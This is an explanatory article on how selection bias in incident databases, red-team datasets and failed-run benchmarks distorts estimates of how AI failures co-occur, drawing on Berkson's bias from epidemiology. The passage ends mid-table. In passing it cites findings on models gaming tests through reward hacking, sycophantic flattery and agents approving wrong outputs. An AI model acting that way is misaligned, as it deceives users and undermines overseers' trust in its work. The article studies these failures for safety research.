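# Sampling bias in red-team and incident data when estimating how AI failures co-occur

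## What it means for AI failures to co-occur, and which records are used to study it

Two AI failures co-occur when both are present in the same case. For example, a chatbot may invent a fact about a real person and disclose that person's home address in the same reply. How often this happens matters because two failures together may do more harm than either alone, and a frequent pair may point to a single weakness, so that one fix could address both.

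Researchers outside the companies that hold usage logs often use incident databases and red-team datasets to study which AI failures occur together. Incident databases collect publicly reported harms from AI systems in use. Red-team datasets hold the results of adversarial testing, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Neither is a random sample of AI use, since a case is included because a journalist wrote about it or a tester went looking for it. If a case's chance of being included depends on which failures it contains, the resulting sampling bias can create an association between failures that is absent in ordinary use, or hide or reverse one that exists.

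### Failures, units and populations

A failure mode is a named way in which an AI system goes wrong, such as leaking private data or giving false information. There is no standard list. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts the failure modes of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) by where they show up in a run: in the reasoning, the control flow or the actions. One of them, "action mismatch", is when an agent picks an action that contradicts its own reasoning. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) instead uses "failure mode" for a condition under which a safety technique may fail to provide safety. Here the term means the fault itself, because counting co-occurrences requires names for faults that someone has observed.

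How a dataset labels failures matters as much as which failures it lists. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, assigns each failed run one of five failure modes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) likewise assigns one primary failure mode to each of 1,331 child-related incidents, and notes as a limitation that contributing failures go uncounted. Single labels are a reasonable way to break failures down by type, but they prevent any pair from appearing in the data, however often failures coincide.

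Two failure modes co-occur when both appear in the same unit of analysis, which is what an analyst counts as one case: an output, a conversation, an agent run, an incident or a deployed system. A claim about co-occurrence therefore needs to specify the unit and the target population, which is the full set of units the claim is about, such as all conversations with a given chatbot in a year.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a question format that requires an analyst to state both. Each question specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a countable risk event and a period. In their example, the subject and opportunity are conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts, or failing to discourage them,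 and the period is a calendar year. Mengesha and colleagues designed the format to follow one kind of harm at a time, but an analyst could include two events, provided that both have to happen in the same conversation.

### What two separate rates leave open

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 interactions in a year, each consisting of a prompt and a reply, and these make up the whole target population. Failure A, a leak of private data, occurs in 1% of them, and failure B, a false statement, occurs in 2%. Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The joint rate, which is the share of interactions containing both failures, is then 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. At these rates, 20 interactions contain both failures, 980 contain only A, 1,980 contain only B, and 97,020 contain neither.

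| | B occurs | B does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| A does not occur | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Leaks and false statements are independent in this table. Of the 1,000 interactions with a leak, 20 (2%) also contain a false statement, the same share as among all interactions. Dependence is the degree to which two failures occur together more or less often than their separate rates would give by chance.

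The joint rate can vary widely even when leaks stay at 1% of interactions and false statements at 2%. If every leak comes with a false statement, 1,000 interactions contain both failures and the joint rate is 1%, fifty times the 0.02% expected if the failures were independent. If the two never coincide, the joint rate is zero. A developer who publishes only the two separate rates leaves open whether 20 replies last year contained both failures, or 1,000, or none.

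Co-occurrence matters more when the failures are in safeguards. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failure, where disaster requires all ten to fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as with only one technique. Each technique is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the dependence between failures.

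The running example also shows how much the joint failure rate depends on the unit of analysis. Suppose the 100,000 interactions come from 1,000 users with 100 interactions each, and failures occur independently of one another. The chance that a user encounters at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. About 55% of users therefore encounter both failures during the year, although only 0.02% of interactions contain both. The failures are independent whether counted by user or by interaction. Mistaking the joint rate per user for the joint rate per interaction would overstate the latter by a factor of more than 2,000.

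The inclusion probability is the chance that a unit with given features enters the data. Picking 1,000 of the 100,000 interactions at random gives every interaction the same inclusion probability, 1%, and yields an expected 0.2 double failures. A random sample would need 5,000 interactions to contain one double failure on average. Incident databases and red-team datasets are appealing largely because they concentrate failures that a random sample would almost never catch, but their inclusion probabilities are unequal and usually unknown. Mengesha and colleagues, who apply the term to incidents, rate the inclusion probability high for a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States, and low for a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

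### Three questions that share a name

Writers use "co-occurring" or "correlated" failures for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The simplest case is two failures in one output or run. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents on software engineering tasks, allows a failed run to carry several labels. The most common pair is thrashing, where the agent keeps backtracking, and loss of context, which appear together in 599 failed runs (18.9% of failed runs). *ToolMATH* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of tool use, reports the share of failed runs with one error that also contain another. This share can change when the two errors are swapped. The paper calls these shares diagnostic associations and warns against reading them as causal. Both benchmarks' figures cover only failed runs, so neither is a joint rate over all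 runs. Co-occurrence can also be measured with scores instead of labels. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and untruthfulness across 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models. One AI judge gave both scores in a single call, so the paper interprets the result as co-occurrence within one evaluator.

A separate question is whether two failure tendencies go together in one model. The unit is then the model, so the 100,000 interactions in the running example become a single row, and a study of fifty models has fifty cases. A model can be prone to both leaks and falsehoods without ever producing both in one reply. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for studying failures at this level, on the grounds that alignment failures reflect a model's latent behavioural states more than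 particular prompts. The tendencies need not rise and fall together. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods that train a model to give consistent answers reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the test instead of doing the task, but made sycophancy worse. The effect on sycophancy was strongest in base models and almost absent in models already tuned to follow instructions. This finding concerns how training changes a model's tendencies, and leaves open whether a reply that games a test is also likely to flatter.

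AI failures can also co-occur when two systems fail on the same input. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give a third. That figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, which is their joint failure rate, and they gave the same answer on nearly all of those. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines joint failure and agreement in one measure, dividing the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one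 is wrong.

Polling several models improves safety less when the models share errors. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote reached only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models were making the same mistakes. This result doesn't show whether a single reply that contains a legal error is also likely to leak private data.

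### What the records contain

An incident database is a catalogue of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, modelled on the accident archives that helped make aviation safe. Volunteers and editors submit reports, mostly news articles, and the editors group all the reports on one event under a single incident number, so each row stands for one incident. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports at the time of the paper. Reports carry titles, sources, authors, submitters and dates, and outside groups can add classifications of the harm or the technology. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the project, and a few people do most of the work. By July 2026 the lead editor, Daniel Atherton,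 had contributed 902 new incidents out of some 1,460 in total. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, whose software uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It had produced 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that all such collections depend on what someone chose to publish or submit.

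Red-team datasets record attempts to make a system fail. AI developers, academic groups and contractors produce them, using human testers or automated attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released an early and unusually well documented example from the AI company Anthropic, with 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models of various sizes and kinds. Each row covers one conversation and holds the transcript, the size and type of the model, the worker's description of the plan of attack, the worker's rating of its success from 0 to 4, automated scores for the harmfulness of the plan and of the model's worst reply, an anonymous worker number, and the platform that supplied the worker. For a random sample of 1,000 conversations, reviewers added up to six topic tags per transcript, such as "hate speech" or "violence". The tags describe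 what the attacker was trying to elicit, so two tags on one row don't show that two failures co-occurred, and a row can have both even if the model refused everything.

Neither kind of collection was built to estimate how often failures occur together. McGregor intended the AI Incident Database to help product managers and engineers learn from past mistakes what can go wrong when a system is deployed. He also hoped researchers would use it to track incidents over time, but the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of harmful events. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries from 2025. They estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two entries that described broad patterns. They separately estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in the United States that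 year, based on generalising OpenAI's published figures to other chatbots.

Newer catalogues are more explicit about this limit. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe 487 records of failures and demonstrated vulnerabilities involving AI agents. A record can have several mechanism codes, so it is possible to count how often two codes appear together. But Kumar and colleagues do not treat even the counts of single codes as estimates of prevalence or risk, because the categories overlap and fixed rules assigned some of the codes. They also state that the registry has no deployment denominators, meaning no count of the agent runs from which the failures came.

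An incident database has no rows for interactions in which nothing went wrong. In the running example, it could hold at most the 2,980 interactions with a failure and none of the other 97,020. Without those, an analyst lacks the denominator needed to work out how common either failure is, or how many double failures chance alone would produce. Anthropic's red-team data do include unsuccessful attacks, since the workers reported success in only about 35% of attempts. But each row is an attack, and nobody knows how many ordinary conversations it should represent.

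## Published co-occurrence figures and what each one measures

Researchers have published joint counts, overlap indices and agreement rates for AI failures. A high value in one paper can reflect less dependence than a low value in another, because the papers use different formulas and sets of cases. Most of these figures use one of six general-purpose statistics.

### Six measures on one table

In the running example, 20 interactions have both a leak and a false statement (*a*), 980 have only a leak (*b*), 1,980 have only a false statement (*c*), and 97,020 have neither (*d*). The total, *N*, is 100,000.

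The joint count is *a*, and the joint share is *a* divided by *N*. The Jaccard index divides *a* by the number of units with at least one of the two failures, so it runs from 0 (they never coincide) to 1 (they always do). Lift divides the joint share by the share expected under independence, so a lift of 2 means the pair occurs twice as often as chance would produce. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables and is 0 under independence. The odds ratio divides the odds of a false statement when there is a leak (20 to 980) by the odds when there isn't (1,980 to 97,020). Both odds are 1 to 49, so the odds ratio is 1.

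The table gives all six for the running example and for two variations. One keeps the separate rates at 1% and 2% but has 200 double failures instead of 20. The other has two unrelated failures that each occur in half of all interactions.

| Measure | Formula | Running example | Same rates, 200 double failures | Two independent failures at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint count | *a* | 20 | 200 | 25,000 |
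| Joint share | *a*/*N* | 0.02% | 0.2% | 25% |
| Jaccard index | *a*/(*a*+*b*+*c*) | 0.007 | 0.071 | 0.333 |
| Lift | *aN*/((*a*+*b*)(*a*+*c*)) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Phi | (*ad*−*bc*)/√((*a*+*b*)(*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)) | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | *ad*/*bc* | 1 | 13.5 | 1 |

The joint count needs only cell *a*, and the joint share needs *a* and the total. The Jaccard index needs *a*, *b* and *c*, but not *d*. This makes it convenient for incident databases, which have no rows for uneventful interactions. Lift, phi and the odds ratio all need *d*, either directly or through the total.

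Because the Jaccard index leaves out *d*, it can be high for unrelated failures that are both common. The two unrelated failures in the last column have an index of 0.333, more than four times the index for leaks and false statements, which coincide ten times as often as chance predicts. For independent failures with rates *p* and *q*, the index equals *pq*/(*p*+*q*−*pq*), which rises with either rate. A Jaccard index or a joint count can therefore show dependence only when compared with the value expected by chance, and calculating that value requires the separate rates, which in turn require the total.

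Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the rate of the more common failure, so its maximum is 50 for leaks and false statements but only 2 for the pair at 50%. Phi can reach 1 only when the two failures are equally common, so even if every leak came with a false statement, phi would be only 0.70. The odds ratio has no upper limit, but it becomes infinite when one failure never occurs without the other.

The coding benchmark *IDE-Bench* uses the Jaccard index to compare which of its 80 tasks two models solve at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.2 solved 76 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 71, and they solved 70 of the same tasks, for an index of 0.909. Two models with those success rates would score about 0.85 even if their successes were independent, because both solve nearly every task. Most of what *IDE-Bench* describes as high overlap is therefore expected from the success rates alone.

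Counting failures instead of successes lowers the Jaccard index to 0.30 and raises lift from 1.04 to 6.7. GPT-5.2 failed on four tasks, Claude Sonnet on nine, and both on three, whereas only 0.45 shared failures would be expected if their failures were independent. The odds ratio is 35 either way, since swapping success for failure leaves *ad*/*bc* unchanged. All of this dependence comes from the three shared failures, on tasks that none of the 15 models in the benchmark solved.

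### Overlapping labels in incident collections

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) applied the Jaccard index to 962 incidents downloaded from the AI Incident Database in March 2025. The unit is any incident listed in the database. The index measures overlap between harmed groups, such as users, employees or members of the public, and does not measure whether two failure modes were present. Two of the researchers assigned the victims in each incident to as many of eight groups as applied, and cross-checked each other's labels.

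Harm reached the public in 39% of the incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. If the tags were independent, these rates would give an index of about 0.22 for the public and vulnerable individuals, and 0.21 for users and vulnerable individuals. Richards and colleagues plot the index for each pair and comment that vulnerable individuals are not uncommonly harmed in the same incidents as users or the public. This comment describes frequency and would be true even if the tags were independent.

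Part of the overlap comes from the definitions. A pupil harmed at school counts as "vulnerable" for being a child and as "public" because children can't opt out of school, so a single victim produces a pair. The index treats this the same way as an incident in which the two tags refer to different people. For example, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist replies that harmed its users and also vulnerable people who had never used it.

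*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* publishes joint counts for its 1,331 child-related incidents, of which 1,143 come from the OECD monitor. An incident qualifies if it became public, plausibly affected a minor, and was reported in enough detail for annotators to code a harm and a failure. Each incident has one failure mode and, where the reporting allows, one code for harm to an individual and one for harm to a wider population. The paper counts how often each failure mode occurs with each harm, and how often each individual harm occurs with each population harm.

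According to the paper's abstract, harm co-occurs most often with deployment, governance and misuse failures rather than model defects. Practically every incident has a harm code and exactly one failure mode, so a failure mode's co-occurrence with harm measures little more than how often annotators chose that mode. They assigned 779 incidents to human, organisational and deployment failures, and 196 to failures of the model itself.

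Counts for particular kinds of harm are more informative, and the paper gives enough totals to compute lift for several of them. The most frequent failure mode is "contextual norms violation", where a system breaches expectations for its setting. One of the paper's examples is Snap's chatbot discussing age-inappropriate topics with 13-year-olds.

| Failure mode | Harm to the individual | Observed | Expected by chance | Lift |
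|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual norms violation | Representation and dignity | 147 | 142 | 1.03 |
| Contextual norms violation | Psychological | 117 | 122 | 0.96 |
| Overreliance or misleading human-like design | Psychological | 49 | 45 | 1.09 |
| Contextual norms violation | Sexualisation or sexual exploitation | 138 | 134 | 1.03 |
| Malicious use | Sexualisation or sexual exploitation | 100 | 77 | 1.31 |
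| Governance or regulatory non-compliance | Sexualisation or sexual exploitation | 78 | 76 | 1.02 |

Most of these pairs occur about as often as expected from the frequencies of the two codes. The exception is malicious use with sexualisation or exploitation, which has a smaller count than contextual norms violation but the highest lift in the table, with an odds ratio of 1.7. The paper argues that controls on misuse alone would miss most of the 447 sexualisation and exploitation incidents. This follows from the counts, because 347 of those incidents have a primary failure other than malicious use. Counts help estimate how many cases a fix might reach, whereas lift measures whether two codes occur together more often than their frequencies explain.

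The same check applies to representational harm to an individual and representational or toxic harm to a population, the pair that the paper calls the strongest co-occurrence. These are the largest categories of individual and population harm, so they would occur together by chance in about 170 incidents, more than any other pair.

Coding disagreements add to the uncertainty. On 150 randomly chosen incidents, the annotators' agreement on failure modes had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the paper treats its failure-mode findings as provisional. Agreement was lowest on separating contextual norms violation from governance non-compliance, and improper use from malicious use. The lift of 1.31 depends on where the annotators drew the line between improper and malicious use.

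None of these pairs consists of two failures, because the single-label rule excludes such pairs. For example, the paper describes a case at a Baltimore-area high school in which a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. The annotators coded a reliability failure. They also noted that the school had no human confirmation step before an armed response, but didn't count this.

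*Diagnosing with Insights* uses a similar rule. Its diagnostic tool for AI agents collects several candidate failures from a run, with evidence for each, then selects the one that best explains the bad outcome. A study of co-occurrence could use the candidate list but not the final diagnosis, which keeps only one failure.

### Pairs of faults in failed runs

*IDE-Bench* counts pairs of failures. It gave 15 models five attempts at each of its 80 tasks, or 6,000 runs, and looked for 12 failure modes in the runs that failed. It assigned the labels by applying fixed rules to the logs. An agent is thrashing if it edits the same file more than four times, and it has lost context if it re-reads the same file more than five times. Its editing is premature if it read fewer than three different files before its first edit.

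The published percentages imply about 3,170 failed runs. Premature editing appears in 1,998 of them, thrashing in 894 and context loss in 875. These totals make it possible to calculate all the measures for the three most frequent pairs.

| Pair | Observed | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Lift | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrashing and context loss | 599 | 247 | 0.51 | 2.4 | 0.55 | 14.7 |
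| Premature editing and thrashing | 584 | 563 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 1.15 |
| Premature editing and context loss | 435 | 551 | 0.18 | 0.79 | −0.17 | 0.46 |

Thrashing and context loss coincide 2.4 times as often as expected by chance. Premature editing and thrashing have almost the same joint count, but only because premature editing occurs in 63% of failed runs, and they coincide about as often as expected by chance. Premature editing and context loss coincide less often than expected by chance.

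The paper interprets the counts of 584 and 435 as suggesting that acting too early often cascades into the other two problems. That may well happen in some runs, but the counts aren't evidence for it. If premature editing made context loss more likely, one would expect a lift above 1, but it is 0.79.

The mix of models may also explain the low figure. Premature editing appears in 80–95% of the failed runs of open-weight and lightweight models, which often stop early. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 11 steps per run, which leaves few chances to re-read one file six times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 34 steps, and 75% of its failed runs show context loss. Pooling these models would produce a negative association even if premature editing had no effect on context loss within any of them.

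The strong association between thrashing and context loss needs similar caution. Both labels are thresholds on repeated actions, so a long run is more likely to cross both. Agents in the benchmark also go straight back to reading after 56% of their edits, so an agent stuck in one loop of editing and re-reading a file can get both labels for what a developer would consider one problem. Pooling the models may also contribute to the association. About 70% of the failed runs of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast show thrashing and 64% show context loss. If the two were independent within that model, about 45% of those runs would show both. Across all models, the share expected by chance is only 8%.

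All of these figures cover only failed runs. This restriction can change the measured association between two faults, because both affect whether a run fails. The benchmark's labelling rules for thrashing, context loss and premature editing don't mention the outcome, so researchers could apply them to successful runs too.

Work with another set of labels suggests that successful runs would contain many faults. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, defines 14 failure modes for systems of several AI agents. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it as organising 1,642 traces, or logs of runs, from seven agent frameworks, with labels assigned by a language model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST modes to its own agents and compared failed with successful traces. In one mode, "incorrect verification", an agent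 approves a wrong output. This mode appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

A study limited to GPT-OSS-120B's failed traces could show very little about which faults accompany incorrect verification. Incorrect verification appears in 94% of those traces, so no other fault can have a lift above about 1.06 with it. Including the successful traces would provide far more variation.

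MAST percentages also need care before anyone uses them to calculate an expected joint rate. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives 9.1% as the overall prevalence of incorrect verification. This is presumably a share of all the labels assigned. It can't be a share of traces, because the mode appears in at least 14% of successful traces and 66% of failed ones for each of the three models tested. Multiplying two shares of labels doesn't give the joint rate expected by chance. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking the work of multiple agents, leaves out MAST's mode frequencies because the percentages in its earlier drafts differ from the latest revision of the taxonomy. To find out whether two of the 14 modes go together, an analyst needs their joint count as well as their separate counts, all from the same set of labelled traces.

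### Agreement between models that are both wrong

The agreement rate that Kim and colleagues report for pairs of models is not one of the six measures. They included only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right, and that agreement provides little information about their errors.

They also found 42.3% agreement on a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, compared with 60% on the leaderboard with 71 models. The lower figure is further above chance. Most questions on the second leaderboard have ten options, so models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match only 12.7% of the time, compared with a third on the first. Every pair of models on the second leaderboard agreed more often than its random baseline, as did 97.5% of pairs on the first.

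An agreement rate of this kind can occur with any amount of dependence between the failures themselves. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 6 of those, the agreement rate is 60%. If they are wrong on the same 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60, the rate is also 60%. Joint failure is ten times as common in the second case, with a lift of 10 instead of 1.

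Comparing models with the random baseline also tends to exaggerate how much they share errors, because wrong answers are rarely equally tempting. If two models independently picked among three wrong answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they would match 54% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and attributes this largely to attractive wrong options. Whether this counts as correlated failure depends on the purpose of the estimate. A user who polls several models gets the same wrong answer whatever the cause, but the cause may be the question more than anything the models have in common.

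Kim and colleagues do have evidence that models' errors are linked. On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, but this is harder to interpret because the questions that two accurate models both get wrong are likely to be unusually hard or misleading.

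*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) measures joint failure directly. It reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. Even if every model had been wrong on 80% of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three such cases. This is strong evidence that errors were dependent across the benchmark, though differences in question difficulty could explain much of that dependence.

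### What each figure supports

| Source | Unit | Which units count | Labelling rule | Measure | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Incident | Listed in the AI Incident Database | Several harmed groups allowed | Jaccard index | The collection |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Incident | Publicly reported, child-related, detailed enough to code | One primary failure mode, up to two harm codes | Joint count | The collection |
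| *IDE-Bench* | Agent run | Failed runs | Several failure modes allowed, assigned by fixed rules | Joint count and share | Failed runs |
| *Think Locally, Explain Globally* | Agent trace | Failed and successful traces, separately | MAST failure modes | Share with a single mode | Single faults in its own agents' runs |
| Kim and colleagues | Question answered by two models | Both answers wrong | Comparison with the answer key | Share of matching wrong answers | Shared errors on the benchmark |

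Figures from the two incident studies, such as the 100 of 1,331 catalogued incidents that combine malicious use with sexualisation or exploitation, describe only the catalogued incidents. Neither study has a count of uses or a known probability that an incident would be included, so these figures can't be used to estimate how likely that combination is when children use AI.

*IDE-Bench* comes closer to a rate over all cases because its total number of runs is known. Thrashing and context loss occurred together in at least 599 of roughly 6,000 runs, or about 10%, and any successful runs that crossed both thresholds would raise that figure. The benchmark gives each of its 15 models and 80 tasks equal weight, but developers use some models far more than others and bring them different problems, so the rate in everyday coding could be higher or lower.

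## How selection changes an observed association

Incident databases and collections of failed runs are more likely to include some combinations of failures than others. As a result, the odds ratio between two failures in the records can differ from the one in ordinary use. The two ratios differ by a factor that depends only on four inclusion probabilities, one for each combination of the two failures being present or absent. Analysts rarely know these probabilities, but they can still use the formula to tell which kinds of selection distort an association, and in which direction.

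### The selection bias factor

The four cells of the earlier table divide the target population into *a* units with both failures, *b* with only A, *c* with only B, and *d* with neither. Each cell has its own inclusion probability, and multiplying a cell's count by that probability gives the expected number of records from that cell.

| Failures present | Units in the population | Inclusion probability | Expected records |
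|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *a* | s₁₁ | *a* × s₁₁ |
| A only | *b* | s₁₀ | *b* × s₁₀ |
| B only | *c* | s₀₁ | *c* × s₀₁ |
| Neither | *d* | s₀₀ | *d* × s₀₀ |

Calculating the odds ratio from the expected records, and collecting the inclusion probabilities at the end, gives:

observed odds ratio = (*ad*/*bc*) × (s₁₁ × s₀₀)/(s₁₀ × s₀₁)

The first fraction is the true odds ratio, and the second is the selection bias factor. If the factor is 3, two unrelated failures will have an observed odds ratio of 3, and a pair with a true odds ratio of 2 will have an observed odds ratio of 6. The factor doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more records in the same way makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

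The factor comes from epidemiology. *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations* (Chin, Foxman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to studies that test patients for two respiratory viruses at once, which is much like looking for two failures in one record. Researchers sometimes find fewer double infections than expected by chance and infer that one virus blocks the other. But they usually test people who are ill enough to seek care, and either virus can make a person ill. Illness is therefore a collider, meaning a variable that two others influence. Studying only ill people can create or change an association between the viruses, a distortion called collider bias. With AI failures, the collider is inclusion in the data.

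In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, the probability of symptoms is 1 for people with both viruses, 0.3 and 0.2 for people with only one, and 0.1 for people with neither. The factor is (1 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.2), or 1.67, so two unrelated viruses would seem positively associated. If the probability for people with neither virus were 0.01, the factor would be 0.17 and the viruses would seem negatively associated. The direction of the bias can thus depend on how likely people with neither virus are to have symptoms. Incident databases are an extreme case, because an interaction in which nothing went wrong has almost no chance of being recorded in one.

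The formula also shows that a positive association can have two explanations. As Chin and colleagues point out, an excess of double infections among ill people could mean that the viruses tend to infect the same people, or that infection with both is especially likely to cause symptoms. Similarly, an excess of incident reports that combine leaks with false statements could mean that chatbots tend to produce both at once, or that journalists find the combination especially newsworthy.

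### When selection leaves the association alone

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, prove a theorem about two yes-or-no variables that are independent in the population. Among cases with a given value of the collider, such as those that entered a dataset, the odds ratio between the variables equals the selection bias factor. The theorem also gives the covariance and the risk difference, which here is the rate of failure B when A is present minus its rate when A is absent. These two depend on how common the failures are, but their sign is always that of s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁. All three measures therefore agree on the direction of the bias, and there is none when:

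s₁₁/s₀₀ = (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀)

Nguyen and colleagues describe this condition as the absence of interaction on the ratio scale. If each failure alone multiplies the chance of inclusion by some factor, the two together must multiply it by the product of those factors. For example, suppose an interaction with neither failure has a 0.1% chance of entering the data, and a leak or a false statement alone raises this to 1%. Each failure multiplies the chance by ten, so an interaction with both would need a 10% chance for the odds ratio to stay correct.

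Selection can still bias the association when the two failures' effects on the chance of being in the data add together. If each failure alone raises that chance by 0.9 percentage points, from 0.1% to 1%, both together raise it to 1.9%. Double failures are then almost twice as likely to be in the data as single ones, but the selection bias factor is only 0.19, so two unrelated failures appear to have a strong negative association.

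We would expect roughly additive effects if each failure had its own separate chance of attracting notice. Let m₀ be the chance that nothing other than the two failures brings an interaction to notice, and let m₁ and m₂ be the chances that the leak and the false statement escape notice. A double failure stays out of the data only if all three happen, so s₁₁ is 1 − m₀m₁m₂. If we write the other probabilities the same way, s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁ simplifies to −m₀(1−m₁)(1−m₂), which is never positive. Separate detection can therefore lower the odds ratio but cannot raise it. Selection can raise it only if the combination attracts more notice than the two failures would separately.

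Taking a random sample from a biased dataset doesn't remove the bias. Nguyen and colleagues consider a sample in which every hospital patient is equally likely to be included, whatever their reason for admission. Their formula gives this sample the same selection bias factor as all the hospital's patients, provided that nobody outside the hospital can enter the sample. By the same reasoning, if annotators choose 150 incidents at random from a database, their sample has the same selection bias factor as the database.

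### Berkson's hospital patients

The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described the problem in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), using a hypothetical study of whether gall-bladder disease contributes to diabetes. Later writers debated the resulting false association under the names Berkson's fallacy, Berkson's paradox and Berkson's bias, as Snoep, Morabia and colleagues recount in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (2014).

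Kraus (1954), in *The Use of Hospital Data*, summarises the example. An investigator compares hospital patients who have diabetes with those who have refractive errors (eyesight defects such as short-sightedness), and checks how many in each group also have gall-bladder disease. Each of the three conditions has its own probability of bringing someone to hospital. Together, these probabilities can produce an association between diabetes and gall-bladder disease that doesn't exist in the population.

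Suppose that diabetes puts 5% of people who have it in hospital, refractive errors 20%, and gall-bladder disease 10%, and that each condition leads to admission independently of the others. A diabetic who also has gall-bladder disease then has a 14.5% chance of admission (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), which is 2.9 times the chance for diabetes alone. For someone with refractive errors, gall-bladder disease raises the chance from 20% to 28%, which is 1.4 times. Gall-bladder disease will therefore be more overrepresented among hospitalized diabetics than among hospitalized patients with refractive errors, and the hospital odds ratio will be 2.9/1.4, or about 2.1, even if the odds ratio in the general population is 1.

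The bias is upward here, even though the conditions act separately, because the comparison group has refractive errors, which bring people to hospital more often than diabetes does. If diabetes and refractive errors had the same admission rate, the bias would disappear. Kraus notes that a false association is especially likely when the two rates differ considerably.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a population of ten million and a hospital table, both from Berkson's paper. In the population, 3% of people have gall-bladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 28 of 576 diabetics (4.9%) and 1,326 of 40,362 other patients (3.3%) have gall-bladder disease, an odds ratio of 1.5. The implied chance of being in the hospital sample is 0.93% with both diseases, 0.56% with only diabetes, 0.45% with only gall-bladder disease and 0.41% with neither. If each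 disease multiplied that chance by the same factor whether or not the other was present, the chance with both would be about 0.62%.

For decades it was unclear how much Berkson's bias mattered in real data, and Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, quotes a 1974 review that considered its practical importance unproven. Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, tested it with household surveys that recorded people's illnesses and recent hospital stays, so they could compare a general population sample with the people in it who had been in hospital. Sackett reproduces two of the comparisons, covering 2,784 people, of whom 257 had been in hospital in the previous six months.

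| Conditions | Odds ratio, everyone | Odds ratio, hospital subset | In hospital: both conditions | First only | Second only | Neither |
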